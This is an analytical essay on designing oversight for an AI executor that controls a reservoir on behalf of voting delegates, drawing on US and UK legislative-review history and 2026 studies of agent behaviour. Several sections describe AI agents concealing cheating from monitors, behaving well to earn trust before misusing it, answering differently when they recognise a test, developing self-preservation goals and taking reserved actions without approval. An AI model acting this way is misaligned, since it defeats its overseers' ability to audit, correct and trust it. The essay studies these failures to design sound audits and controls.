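Human legislatures rarely reverse an executive that is still in office. In the United States, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress quickly cancel an agency's new rule. The Senate needs only a simple majority, but the president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) counts one use before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. Most came soon after a change of president, when the new president was willing to cancel a predecessor's rules. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists another 17 resolutions that presidents vetoed.

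Congress has had even less success in ending national emergencies, which give presidents access to extra legal powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), members had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency as of February 2025, and only one had become law. The R Street Institute (2020) counted five resolutions on war powers and arms sales that Congress sent to the president in two years. The president vetoed all five, and Congress failed to override any of the vetoes.

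A veto can't explain the British figures. UK ministers make much detailed law through statutory instruments, and most of these stand unless either House of Parliament objects within 40 days. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, found that since 1946 the House of Commons had rejected only six instruments that ministers had already signed into law under this procedure, the last in 1979. Mitchell, in *The dangers of delegated legislation*, cites a broader count from a 2016 lecture by the former judge Lord Judge. Across both Houses and all kinds of instrument, 17 out of 170,000 had been rejected since 1950, or one in 10,000.

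Part of the reason is that the government controls most of the Commons' timetable. There were more than 800 of these already signed instruments in the 2019–21 session. Members asked to debate 13 of them and got eight debates, five of them after the 40 days had run out.

### Whether rare reversal means power or anticipation

The low reversal counts don't measure how much power an executive has. An executor that knows the rules in the reservoir table is not reversed in any row. If a simple majority can reverse it without giving anything up, it releases 50 because it expects a release of 70 to be corrected. If reversal needs 67 votes, it releases 70 because it expects no correction. Neither case has a reversal, but the delegates get what they voted for only in the first.

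Researchers disagree about which case US presidents resemble. In the Niskanen Center's podcast *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023), the political scientist Jon Rogowski describes a collection of about 34,000 presidential directives from 1946 to 2020, of which perhaps a fifth were significant. He and a co-author found that presidents issued no fewer directives, and possibly more, when the other party controlled Congress, which suggests that they did not hold back for fear of it. They did rely more on memoranda and other documents that attract less attention than executive orders, a shift that earlier studies would have missed if they counted only executive orders.

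The same podcast presents the opposing view, held by Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner, that major unilateral acts are rare because presidents fear a public backlash, which could lead Congress and the courts to act. *Defeat is an orphan* goes further for small uses of military force, arguing that lawmakers often want the president to intervene but prefer not to share the blame if the intervention fails. On this account, a president who acts alone may be doing what Congress wants.

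Kriner (2026) has since described a hard case for the anticipation view in *Not with a Bang but a Whimper*. Kriner reports that by summer 2025 the Trump administration had, by some estimates, frozen or cancelled more than $400 billion of spending, much of it without asking Congress. It also imposed tariffs that could raise $3.3 trillion over ten years. Fewer than 40% of Americans supported the attempts to freeze or cancel spending, and the tariffs were similarly unpopular, but Congress offered almost no formal resistance that year. When President Nixon withheld far less money, Congress passed a law restricting the practice. Kriner attributes the difference to party loyalty and to a president who cares more about core supporters than about the median voter.

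In February 2026, the House passed a resolution against the tariffs on Canada by 219 votes to 211 (Fortune, 2026). House leaders had kept the resolution from a vote for months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and it still faced a possible veto.

The anticipation view may well be right about some presidents and subjects and wrong about others. *Presidential Unilateral Power* (Rogowski and Lowande, 2021) reviewed a quarter-century of research and called the evidence "conflicting and perhaps unreliable". Unlike political scientists, designers of a parliamentary AI can run copies of an executor through the same week under different reversal rules. If the executor releases 50 when 51 votes can reverse it and 70 when reversal takes 67, its good behaviour depended on the threat of reversal.

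### Notice before action

The simplest remedy is to make the executor announce an act before carrying it out. This takes little time. Even an hour's notice helped in California, because local managers knew what the river channels could hold. Notice works best when someone can quickly spot the problem and stop the act.

The main drawback is the demand on the delegates' attention. If the executor announces every gate movement, they will probably miss the important notice among the rest. They can reduce the number by asking only about acts above a certain size, but then somebody has to decide which acts qualify. For years the US Department of the Interior didn't regard its land management plans as rules, so it never submitted them to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. Congress cancelled four of them in 2025, only after its audit office had decided that they were rules. At the reservoir,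 the delegates could base the duty to give notice on measurable effects, such as the planned flow. The executor then couldn't avoid the duty by renaming the act, as presidents can by issuing a memorandum instead of an executive order.

### Waiting periods scaled to reversibility

If the executor gives notice but doesn't have to wait, the delegates may learn of an act too late to stop it. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must wait 60 days before a major rule takes effect. A rule can count as major if its annual economic effect is at least $100 million. However, economic size is an imperfect guide to which acts need a waiting period, because an act's cost may not reflect how hard it is to reverse.

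A better rule is for the executor to wait for the delegates' decision when the expected loss from acting first is greater than the cost of waiting, *c*. The expected loss is *pL*, where *p* is the chance that the delegates would reject the act and *L* is the loss that a later reversal couldn't recover. Suppose the executor wants to pay a contractor $100,000, there is a 5% chance that the delegates would object, and a day's delay costs $1,000. If they could never get the money back, the expected loss from paying at once is $5,000, so the executor should wait. If they could recover $90,000, the expected loss is $500, so it should pay now.

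This requires estimates that the executor could slant, so the delegates should sort acts into classes beforehand and set a waiting period for each. Small changes to the gates might need no wait, while a large release of water might wait an hour and a new successor system several sittings. However, waiting preserves the existing situation, which may itself be dangerous. During a flood, keeping the gates closed for an hour can do as much permanent harm as keeping them wide open for an hour.

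The executor also shouldn't control the agenda during the wait. British ministers can let the 40 days run out before members get a debate. The delegates could prevent the executor from doing the same by requiring a vote whenever 25 of them object and putting the act on hold until then. Any of the three blocs could then force a vote, but any of them could also delay acts that most delegates support.

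### Automatic expiry

With automatic expiry, an act lapses unless the delegates renew it. The executor then needs a majority to continue, whereas without expiry its opponents need a majority to stop it. This gives the delegates the advantage that Congress has when a president needs money.

Expiry works only if the executor can't renew its own acts. US national emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them. POGO, a US watchdog group, counted more than 40 in force, the oldest from 1979, and found that administrations routinely renewed them without Congress deliberating. The law also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. The Congressional Research Service found that one Senate committee did so in 1980, but found no public record of another such meeting until a member introduced a resolution in the 2005–06 Congress.

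The delegates must also choose carefully what happens when an act lapses. Suppose a release of 70 is about to expire, and the gates will close completely unless the delegates renew it. If they can vote only for or against renewal, blocs A and C will both choose 70 over 0, and the executor wins by 65 votes to 35. If the release would instead return to 50 without renewal, only A's 40 delegates will vote for 70. The safest default is usually the last figure the delegates approved.

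Frequent expiry takes up the delegates' time, and useful arrangements may lapse because the delegates are busy or deadlocked. Expiry also leaves past effects in place. The National Emergencies Act (GovInfo) preserves rights that people acquired and penalties they incurred before an emergency ended. A reservoir's delegates would have to accept past effects, because expiry can't bring back the water.

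### Making reversal easier than enactment

A parliament can require 67 votes for a new policy but let 51 delegates cancel an act of the executor. The high threshold then still protects minorities, but it doesn't protect the executor's acts. A cancellation should only restore the last approved figure. Otherwise a bare majority could use it to set a new policy without 67 votes.

Making reversal easier also helps. If software drafts the motion and the delegates have a guaranteed time to vote, the burden on each delegate might fall from 10 points to 2, and they would leave only releases from 48 to 52 in place. They can also use a single motion to reverse many small departures that would not be worth debating separately.

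The reversal has to cover near-copies of the act, or the executor could respond to the cancellation of a release of 70 by ordering 69. The Congressional Review Act bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form, but judges can disagree about what that phrase covers. In 2025 a US appeals court upheld a rule on reporting data breaches, although Congress had cancelled a broader privacy rule that included similar requirements. The majority compared the two rules as wholes, while the dissenting judge compared only the parts on data breaches and warned that agencies could get around Congress by making minor changes. Delegates can avoid most of this problem by setting a numerical limit, such as "no release above 50 until we vote again".

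Easy reversal makes policy less stable. People who depend on the release can't plan if it changes after every sitting, and a bloc may reopen a bargain once it has received what it was promised. Letting a minority cancel acts would make this worse. If 35 votes were enough to cancel an act, bloc B could stop the executor from carrying out a vote for 50 that B had lost.

### Standing instructions

Of these remedies, only approving an instruction in advance lets a single executor act at full speed. For example, the delegates could let the executor release more water whenever an independent gauge indicates that a flood is coming.

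A standing instruction requires the delegates to foresee the emergency, and an executor can use old permissions for new purposes. The Army Corps relied on its flood-control authority to release water in a dry winter. The tariffs of 2025 relied partly on a 1977 emergency law that doesn't mention tariffs and that no president had used to impose one. Adding more instructions can make this worse. Moe and Howell argue that the growth of legislation gives presidents more freedom, because laws conflict and the president has to reconcile them. A parliament with hundreds of standing instructions would give its executor similar freedom.

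Each instruction should therefore state its purpose, its trigger and how long the permission lasts. Suppose the reservoir's executor may release 70 for up to six hours after the gauge gives a warning, and the release then returns to 50 unless the delegates extend the permission. A false warning would raise the day's average release to 55 and the week's to about 50.7. The delegates should allow only one use between sittings, because an executor that could use the permission again immediately would get around the time limit.

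## Checking that the executor did what was voted

Caps, waiting periods and expiry dates work only if the delegates find out when the executor ignores them. The delegates can't tell from the executor's report alone whether it did what they voted for, even though asking for a report is the easiest way to check. If they vote to release 50 and the executor releases 70, it has a reason to report 50, which is also what a faithful executor would report.

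### What the delegates can't see

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses systems in which one language model assigns tasks to others and combines their answers. It gives three reasons why the supervising model has less information than the models it supervises, and each applies to delegates and their executor.

The executor is hard to check for three reasons. First, it and the delegates work from separate contexts. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. The executor's window is filled with sensor readings, forecasts and messages from the dam's operators, while the delegates' windows are filled with the debate. Second, the executor's policy, the rule that turns what it reads into actions, is opaque even to someone who can inspect the model's weights. Third,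 a model usually explains a decision after making it and may leave out the reasoning that led to it. For example, "The operators were worried about the spillway" may be true without being the reason for releasing 70.

Rauba and colleagues argue that showing a principal everything the executor does would remove much of the point of delegating, because the principal would have to process every tool call, document and line of reasoning. The reading load is greater in a parliament, where 100 delegates who each read the whole log do 100 times the reading of a single supervisor. Their position paper gives good reasons to think an executor could mislead its delegates, but it has no experiment of its own and doesn't measure how often one would.

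Rauba and colleagues also distinguish an agent that misbehaves now and hides it from one that behaves well to gain trust and misuse it later. A check on past releases can catch an executor that is already releasing 70, but not one that releases 50 for a year because it expects the delegates to loosen its cap afterwards. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of the executor's faithfulness than it looks.

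Some measurements support placing the check outside the agent. *CURA* (2026) reports that computer-operating agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable precisely where oversight matters. It proposes instead a monitor based only on the activity visible to the software running the agent. With false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of good runs. At those rates, if one run in 20 went wrong, about three in four alarms would be false, so someone would still have to investigate each alarm. These agents failed at their tasks without trying to evade the monitor, but an unfaithful executor might try to evade it.

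### Inspections and complaints

Legislatures have the same problem with government agencies. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) lists three ways a legislator can learn what an agency did: watch the agency, ask it, or ask a third party who knows. Watching takes time, the agency may hide things, and the third party may lie to serve its own interests.

Political scientists distinguish "police patrol" oversight from "fire alarm" oversight, terms that come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In police patrol oversight, a legislature routinely looks for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In fire alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch an agency and waits for them to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because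 other people spend most of the time and money.

Inspections miss violations in acts that nobody samples, and violations that the inspector looks at but doesn't recognise. Complaints miss violations that hurt nobody who can complain, and violations that the victims don't notice.

A parliamentary AI has an advantage here because its blocs have known interests and can complain when the executor departs from the vote. After a vote for 50, blocs B and C have reason to object if the executor releases 70, and A and C have reason to object if it releases 30. Since 50 is exactly what C wants, any departure hurts C and one of the larger blocs.

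The bloc that gains will stay quiet, though. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) compares this to students, who complain about unexpectedly low grades but not unexpectedly high ones. Bloc A's silence about a release of 70 is therefore no evidence that the executor obeyed.

The losing blocs also have to be able to observe the result. Suppose they see only the water level and know the average inflow but not each week's. The weather moves the level by the equivalent of up to 30 points of release either way, with every amount equally likely and each week independent of the last. If they treat an excess as real once the average is off by twice its standard error, they would notice an extra 20 points a week after about three weeks, but an extra 5 points would take 48 weeks. An executor that takes small amounts could therefore go undetected for most of a year.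 A meter on the outflow would solve this for water, but other decisions have no such meter. The utilitarian bloc in Bostrom's example will never see how its donation affects existential risks, so it needs a receipt from the recipient.

Sometimes no bloc loses enough to object. An executor that postpones gate maintenance to save effort harms all three blocs slightly, and each may leave it to the others to complain. Inspections have to cover such cases.

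### Keeping complaints honest

Bloc B wants 20, so it would gain from a false complaint that lowered the release. Lupia and McCubbins model a complainant who tells a legislator that an agency's proposal is better or worse than the existing policy. Four things help the legislator learn from the message: a penalty for lying, visible actions that burden the person taking them, a complainant who shares the legislator's preferences, and a chance that someone will verify the claim. No single one is required, but if all four are absent, the legislator learns nothing.

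The expected penalty for a false complaint is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that a reviewer checks the complaint. If the penalty is equivalent to 50 points and a reviewer checks one complaint in four, the expected penalty is 12.5 points. B won't lie to gain 10 points but might lie to gain 20. The delegates then know that B's complaint is either true or a lie that would gain B at least 12.5 points.

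Lupia and McCubbins suggest having complaints checked by a rival who would like to expose the complainant. Bloc A fits that role well, because everyone knows it wants higher releases and would be glad to refute B. This check fails when A and B both gain from the same deviation, perhaps because the executor has favoured each of them on a different issue.

True complaints can also be a nuisance. Cameron and Gordon describe research on appeal courts in which a dissenting judge with extreme views protests so often that the higher court stops listening. Bloc B could similarly object to every release above 50, even one of 51. Deducting speaking time from a bloc for each complaint would discourage trivial ones. It would also discourage complaints about small deviations that add up, so the delegates should let a bloc combine many such deviations in one complaint.

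The main warning in Cameron and Gordon's analysis of elections is that voters must be able to check an accusation with almost no effort, because otherwise the accused can call it fake. A delegate's complaint should therefore point to entries in a record that a simple program can compare with the mandate.

### How much auditing deters an executor

Suppose a reviewer audits some of the executor's acts at random, comparing each with the mandate. Auditing deters a deviation if

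audit rate × detection rate × penalty > gain.

The detection rate is the chance that the reviewer recognises a deviation in an act it audits. Suppose a deviation is worth 5 to the executor, the penalty is 100 on the same scale, and the reviewer recognises half of the deviations it examines. The audit rate must exceed 5 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 10%, to deter the executor. If a single act could gain the executor 50, even auditing every such act would only make the expected penalty equal to the gain. The delegates should therefore audit large releases more often than small ones.

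Doubling the audit rate has the same effect as doubling the detection rate, so the delegates should choose whichever costs less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that hold personal data. It favours improving detection because automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three.

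Delegates can audit less if they only want to find out whether the executor deviates at all. If they audit 5% of acts and recognise half of the deviations they examine, they have a 2.5% chance of catching any one deviation. Their chance of catching at least one of 50 independent deviations is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72%. But auditing at this rate wouldn't deter the executor, because it would gain 250 from the 50 deviations and expect only 125 in penalties.

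*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) explains why raising the penalty above 200 may not reduce deviations if the auditor decides how often to audit. Suppose an audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and catching a deviation raises it by 20. If audits detect 50% of deviations, auditing is worthwhile only when more than 10% of acts are deviations. In equilibrium, the executor deviates in 10% of acts, and the auditor audits just often enough to make the executor indifferent between deviating and complying. Doubling the penalty from 100 to 200 lowers the audit rate from 10% to 5% and leaves the deviation rate at 10%.

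Researchers disagree about whether this result holds when the two sides interact repeatedly. The delegates can avoid the problem by voting for a fixed audit rate that the auditor must follow. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses such commitments and also rates that the principal adjusts after seeing the agents' reports. A random draw should pick which acts to audit after the executor has carried them out, so that the executor can't behave well only when it expects an audit.

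### Where the arithmetic fails

*The executor may not care about penalties.* If it is indifferent to dismissal, no amount of auditing will deter it, and audits can only find deviations for the delegates to correct. Designers could try to train an executor to care, but Rauba and colleagues, who favour incentives, concede that custom reward signals haven't stopped models from developing self-preservation goals.

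An executor that does respond to penalties may learn to hide its cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models an agent that learns from penalties and faces some tasks it can't solve. The monitor that triggers the penalties catches 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating. At first, the agent often cheats openly and rarely conceals it. After the penalties begin, it works honestly on the tasks it can solve and conceals its cheating on the others. If the reward for reporting that a task is unsolvable is large enough, the agent reports it instead of cheating. At the reservoir, the executor should get credit for admitting that it couldn't hold the release at 50.

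In the same model, a second, independent monitor that recognises 60% of concealed cheating must audit about 48 cases to have an 80% chance of exposing the concealment. If it recognises only 30%, it must audit about 175.

*Some deviations are hard to tell from obedience.* With the numbers above, even auditing every act won't deter the executor if an audit catches a deviation less than 5% of the time. Audits may catch a slanted forecast less often than that, because a reviewer who sees a wrong forecast can't easily tell bias from bad luck. The same may be true of a generous reading of a vague mandate, because the reviewer has no exact figure to compare with the release.

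*Auditors may share the executor's errors.* *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that a failure could do more damage if monitoring had made people trust those agents more. Five auditors that each detect half of all deviations would together detect about 97% if their errors were independent, but only 50% if they were copies of one model that all missed the same half.

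Shared blind spots also make the calculated chance of catching repeated deviations too high. Suppose all 50 deviations are of one type, which the auditor is equally likely to recognise always or never. Auditing 5% of acts then has about a 46% chance of catching at least one deviation, not 72%. More audits by the same auditor can't raise this above 50%, but a different model, a fixed program or a person might, by recognising deviations that the first auditor can't.

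### The resources to check

Auditing takes time and expertise, and the history of the US Congress suggests that a legislature without them has trouble restraining an executive. *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2015) counts the non-ceremonial executive orders presidents issued each year from 1905 to 2013, and compares years of unified government with years of divided government, when the party opposing the president controlled at least one chamber.

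From 1905 to 1944, US presidents issued 55% more executive orders under divided government than under unified government, but from 1945 to 2013 they issued 10% fewer. Bolton and Thrower argue that a president whose opponents control Congress always has more to gain by going around it, but that Congress only later acquired the means to write restrictive laws and check how presidents carried them out. Congressional committees had slightly more than 300 staff in 1914 and now have over 3,000.

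They tested this explanation directly and found that the effect of divided government changed with both spending on the legislature and the number of committee staff. Their estimates imply that divided government raises the number of orders by about a third when committees have 300 staff and lowers it by about a fifth when they have 3,000. The effect changes direction at roughly 1,100 staff.

The evidence has weak points. Only six years before 1945 had divided government, although finer measures of disagreement between president and Congress give the same result. The postwar effect is small, and it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance if the later period starts in 1946. Staff numbers grew alongside many other changes in American government. There was also no such restraint in Rogowski's broader collection of directives.

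Evidence from the states makes the account more plausible, because different legislatures can be compared over the same period. *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* (Barber, Bolton and Thrower, 2019) examines 24,232 governors' orders from all 50 states between 1993 and 2013. Governors who faced an opposed legislature issued fewer orders if it could retaliate, for example by overriding vetoes or reviewing regulations. In a later book, *Checks in the balance*, Bolton and Thrower accordingly define legislative capacity as resources combined with policymaking powers.

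These studies suggest that giving delegates the right to check the executor will achieve little unless they also have the means to do so. The studies don't show how much checking a parliamentary AI needs, because an executive that issues fewer orders isn't necessarily more faithful.

Delegates need computing time, direct access to the sensors, and analysts of their own. Before 1946, Congress often borrowed expert staff from the agencies it was supposed to oversee. Delegates would be in a similar position if they asked the executor to analyse its own releases. If auditing an act takes as much computing as performing it, auditing 10% of acts takes computing time equal to a tenth of the executor's. The delegates should reserve that time by vote, because an executor that controlled the allocation could leave its auditors with too little.

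### What the record should contain

A reviewer can't audit an act that left no record. Until 1935, US presidents could issue thousands of directives without Congress immediately knowing about them. The Federal Register Act then required the government to publish them. A usable record for the reservoir would include the following.

| Entry | What a reviewer can check with it | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
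| The vote and the exact mandate in force | Whether the executor had permission | The component that counts votes |
| The readings and forecasts available at the time | Whether the act made sense given what the executor knew | The sensors and the forecaster, directly |
| Every command, with its time and sender | What happened between sittings | A separate recorder |
| Blocked commands and gaps in the log | Attempts to exceed the mandate or avoid the log | The recorder |
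| The measured outflow | Whether the commands had the effect reported | An independent meter |
| The executor's reasons, filed before the result | Whether its explanation changed later | The executor |
| The model's version, settings and full input | Whether a rerun produces the same choice | The recorder |

Each command needs its own timestamp because a weekly average can hide large swings. It also needs a recorded sender because several components may act on the same gates. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers for agents partly because some behaviour is a problem only in combination with what other agents do.

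Recording actions without the information behind them can make an executor act worse. Cameron and Gordon discuss politicians who take popular actions that they know won't work, because voters see the action at once and its consequences only later. An executor whose delegates saw only the gates might hold the release at 50 during a storm, even if its mandate allowed more, because that would look obedient. With the forecasts in the record, it could justify the higher release.

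The last row of the table allows a test that has no good equivalent in human government. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that auditors replay episodes under changed conditions. If the executor released 70 and cited a storm warning, a reviewer can rerun the decision without the warning. If the executor still releases 70, the warning probably wasn't the reason. But an executor that recognises the replay as a test could answer differently, so the reviewer should make the replay look like an ordinary decision.

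### Who should keep the record

The executor shouldn't keep the log, for the same reason that its reports aren't enough. A small fixed program between the executor and the gates would be safer, recording each command before passing it on. The program doesn't have to decide which commands are important, so it has little discretion to misuse. AgentCity uses a blockchain for its logs, but a single parliamentary AI could simply give every bloc a copy of the log and compare the copies. Reviewers should also compare the log with the independent meter's readings, because an executor that found another way to move the gates would leave no entry.

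Congress faced a similar choice in 1921, when it moved the auditing of agencies from the Treasury, a cabinet department, to a new General Accounting Office. President Wilson had vetoed an earlier bill because it let only Congress remove the office's head. Delegates need the same protection from their executor, so it should have no power to replace or reconfigure the recorder. They also need protection from one another, because if a bare majority could switch off the recorder, blocs A and C could hide a broken promise to B. Requiring every bloc's consent would prevent this, but it would also let a single bloc obstruct a necessary repair.

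The delegates won't read most of the log, and whoever summarises it for them can influence what they notice. Each bloc should therefore be able to search the full log and choose its own summariser.

The pretended lottery in Newberry and Ord's voting rule won't work if delegates have full access to the tallies, because they would soon see that it isn't real. A designer could show the tallies only to an auditor, but then a bloc couldn't check for itself that the executor's mandate matched the vote. It would be simpler to tell the delegates the true rule or hold a real lottery.

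## Testing executors built from language models

Designers can also test an executor directly by giving a language-model agent a decision and recording what it does. In 2026 several groups ran experiments on parts of the executor's job. Their agents mostly served one user, or several users in a fixed order of authority, so the results apply to a parliament only by analogy. Most of the models are also less capable than today's best. The failure rates therefore matter less than the kinds of failure and the methods for detecting them.

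Researchers often call these failures goal drift, meaning that an agent gradually departs from the goal it received. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. In the paper's example, an agent has already found the actress it needs to answer a question, but it runs three more searches on the same film. The term "goal drift" covers forgetting an instruction, misapplying it and disobeying it, which need different remedies.

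### Reservations lost or ignored in a handoff

Delegates may attach a reservation to a vote, which names an act that the executor may not take without further approval. For example, bloc B might accept a release of 50 only if the executor leaves the drought reserve alone until a new vote. If the executor has a lead agent and several sub-agents, this condition has to reach any sub-agent that can open the reserve.

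*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare, to test whether such limits survive. Each task asked for preparatory work and reserved certain actions, about three on average, for the user's approval. In one task, the agents had to check pending supplier payments and draft a batch without paying anyone. The payment tool was available alongside the drafting tools, and nobody tried to trick the agents into using it.

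The table shows averages for five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required steps completed | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peers who pass work to one another | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Adding a third level of supervisors raised completed work by half a point and unauthorised action by eight points. Adding peers had no such effect, so the number of agents alone doesn't explain the increase. Deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and more tool calls, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of depth.

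Xu and colleagues argue that limits get lost when agents restate a task for one another. They used a language model as a judge to look for limits that had weakened or disappeared, and it placed more than 70% of these losses at the first handoff. But in three-level hierarchies of the model Qwen3.7 Plus, most agents that took reserved actions had apparently received the limit. Agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the judge found a lost or weakened limit in only 1.3%. The judge missed about a sixth of the losses that people had identified in a validation set, far too few to explain the difference.

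OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite pattern. Hierarchies of only Sol agents lost the limit in almost half of the tasks but took reserved actions in only 1.0%. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead and used a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 Nano, for the workers, the hierarchies lost the limit about as often but took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks. With Nano in every role, they did so in about 9%. The user could therefore have learned very little about the mixed team's risk by testing Sol alone, so delegates have to test the whole executor, as they do for bias.

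They also compared two defences. One checks every action against a policy drawn from the user's original request and stored outside the team. The other passes the policy from agent to agent, and each agent may tighten it but not loosen it. The passed-along policy stopped every reserved action, but the agents tightened it so much that in the worst case it blocked 54.5% of the required actions they attempted. Checking against the original policy blocked at most 3.5% of required actions. It reduced reserved actions for every model but did not eliminate them. At the reservoir, a fixed program should likewise compare each sub-agent's command with the mandate the delegates approved, not with the lead agent's summary of it.

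### Votes that are not carried through

An executor can also receive the whole mandate and still not follow it. Suppose the delegates vote to inspect the gates, then warn the town, then raise the release. An executor that skips the warning may still bring the water to the right level, and it would then get full marks on a test that checks only the level.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents followed their plans separately from whether they succeeded. Models chose one of four kinds of plan: a fixed list of steps, a step-by-step plan revised along the way, a tree of subgoals, or a search that tries several plans and keeps the best result. In one condition, a general-purpose agent received the plan as text. In another, software built for that kind of plan controlled the order of the work.

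The general-purpose agent running DeepSeek-V4 kept to its declared plan in 27% of runs on ALFWorld, a set of 134 tasks in a simulated household. The rate was 37% for plans of four or five steps and 21% for plans of six or seven. The agent's success rate was 48%, and matching software raised this to 92%.

The second figure overstates the software's benefit, because it comes from using search on every task, which allows several attempts at each one. Enforcing a tree of subgoals gave 0.84, and enforcing a fixed list gave 0.56. When the model chose the kind of plan for each task, the rate was 0.72. An executor can try several releases in a simulation, but it can't release the water several ways and keep the best result, so 0.84 is a better guide to what enforcement might add. The 27% figure is also rough, since two people who judged a sample of runs agreed only weakly about whether the agent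 had kept to its plan.

The experiment supports using code to enforce the order of steps when the order matters. A program could block any increase in the release until a separate log shows that the warning was sent to the town. Enforcement doesn't make the plan itself good, though. Enforcing the step-by-step plans on ALFWorld ensured that every declared step was carried out, but DeepSeek-V4 still failed more than a third of the tasks.

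An executor might forget the vote for 50, or it might remember the figure and apply it to the wrong gate. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) calls losing the plan "commitment drift" and losing track of what it refers to "binding drift". Arjmandi built a game-playing agent in which a fixed program stores the plan and a language model can only make proposals. Removing the stored plan raised the rate of abandoned steps from 0 to 1.00, but the agent still made no errors about which object a step referred to.

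This separation is less impressive than it looks. When the stored plan was removed, the software still worked out what the plan would have been but never showed it to the agent, so the agent could hardly have followed it. Errors about objects stayed at zero because code handled the aiming in every version. The abandonment figure comes from two runs of one game, and the agent completed no levels in 52 runs.

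The distinction is still useful for reading a test log. If an executor stops adjusting the gates after a few hours, it needs to be shown the mandate again. If it adjusts the wrong gate, it needs clearer labels or a program that checks the target. Measurement errors can also mislead testers. In one of Arjmandi's runs, a bug in the measuring software credited 96 clicks to the wrong objects, which looked like drift by the agent.

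Another remedy is a supervisor that watches the agent and intervenes. Shen and colleagues trained one on search tasks, and it raised a single agent's average score by 6.66 points. Without training, the same supervisor added 1.84 points. In a team of agents with five roles, the trained supervisor raised the score by 5.34 points, while the untrained one lowered it. A supervisor therefore needs its own test before delegates rely on it.

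### Repealed decisions that still have effect

When delegates repeal a mandate, the executor has to stop following it. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks in coding, mathematics and other fields into conversations in which a simulated user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. They kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade.

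Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.476 on 627 tasks when the conversations contained between one and two outdated instructions on average, and 0.384 when they contained almost five. The drop is much larger when the baseline has no changes of mind. On a smaller set of 125 tasks, eight models fully solved 58% to 64% when they received the final request directly, and 18% to 26% when they had to work it out from the conversations with the most outdated instructions.

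Longer conversations don't explain most of this drop. When the user stated the final request at the start and then confirmed it for the same number of turns, the average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message. When the user changed their mind during the conversation, it was 0.469.

Some of these failures look more like mistakes in carrying out a new instruction than obedience to a repealed one. When Zhang and colleagues inspected the runs, they found that agents often did leave out a deleted requirement. In tasks that involved calling software functions, a common error was to put a replacement value in the wrong place.

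Giving the agent an updated list of the requirements still in force raised one model's score on conversations of medium difficulty from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549. That was still well below the 0.778 for a single message, perhaps because the agent could also see the whole conversation.

The executor should therefore receive one consolidated mandate after each sitting, and probably not the debate and repealed motions that preceded it. Withholding the debate conflicts with letting the executor consult recorded reasons when a vote is unclear. A separate interpreter could keep the record and answer the executor's questions about it, so that outdated figures stay out of the executor's context.

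### How errors accumulate

A small error rate can become a large one when agents pass a mandate along a chain. If each handoff preserves the mandate 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that it survives 20 handoffs is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

About a third of mandates would arrive damaged. For 95% to arrive intact, each handoff would have to succeed about 99.74% of the time.

The calculation assumes that every handoff is equally risky and that a damaged mandate never recovers. In *MASDRIFT*, most losses came at the first handoff, so a chain of 20 might do much better than 67% if its first handoff were reliable. If all 20 agents read the delegates' own mandate instead of the previous agent's version, and each had a 98% chance of understanding it, the last agent's chance would also be 98%.

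*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how errors accumulate in a related task. Nineteen models edited real documents and then undid each edit, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into categories and merging it again. A perfect model would restore the original each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, had preserved 96.8% of the content after two edits. Losing the same fraction in each later pair of edits would leave about 72% after 20 edits, but the model preserved 80.9%.

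About 80% of the damage came from a few large errors, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points in one edit and its reversal. Gemini made at least one such error in 38% of its runs. At the reservoir, 20 handoffs are therefore more likely to produce one badly wrong release than a gradual decline from 50 to 45.

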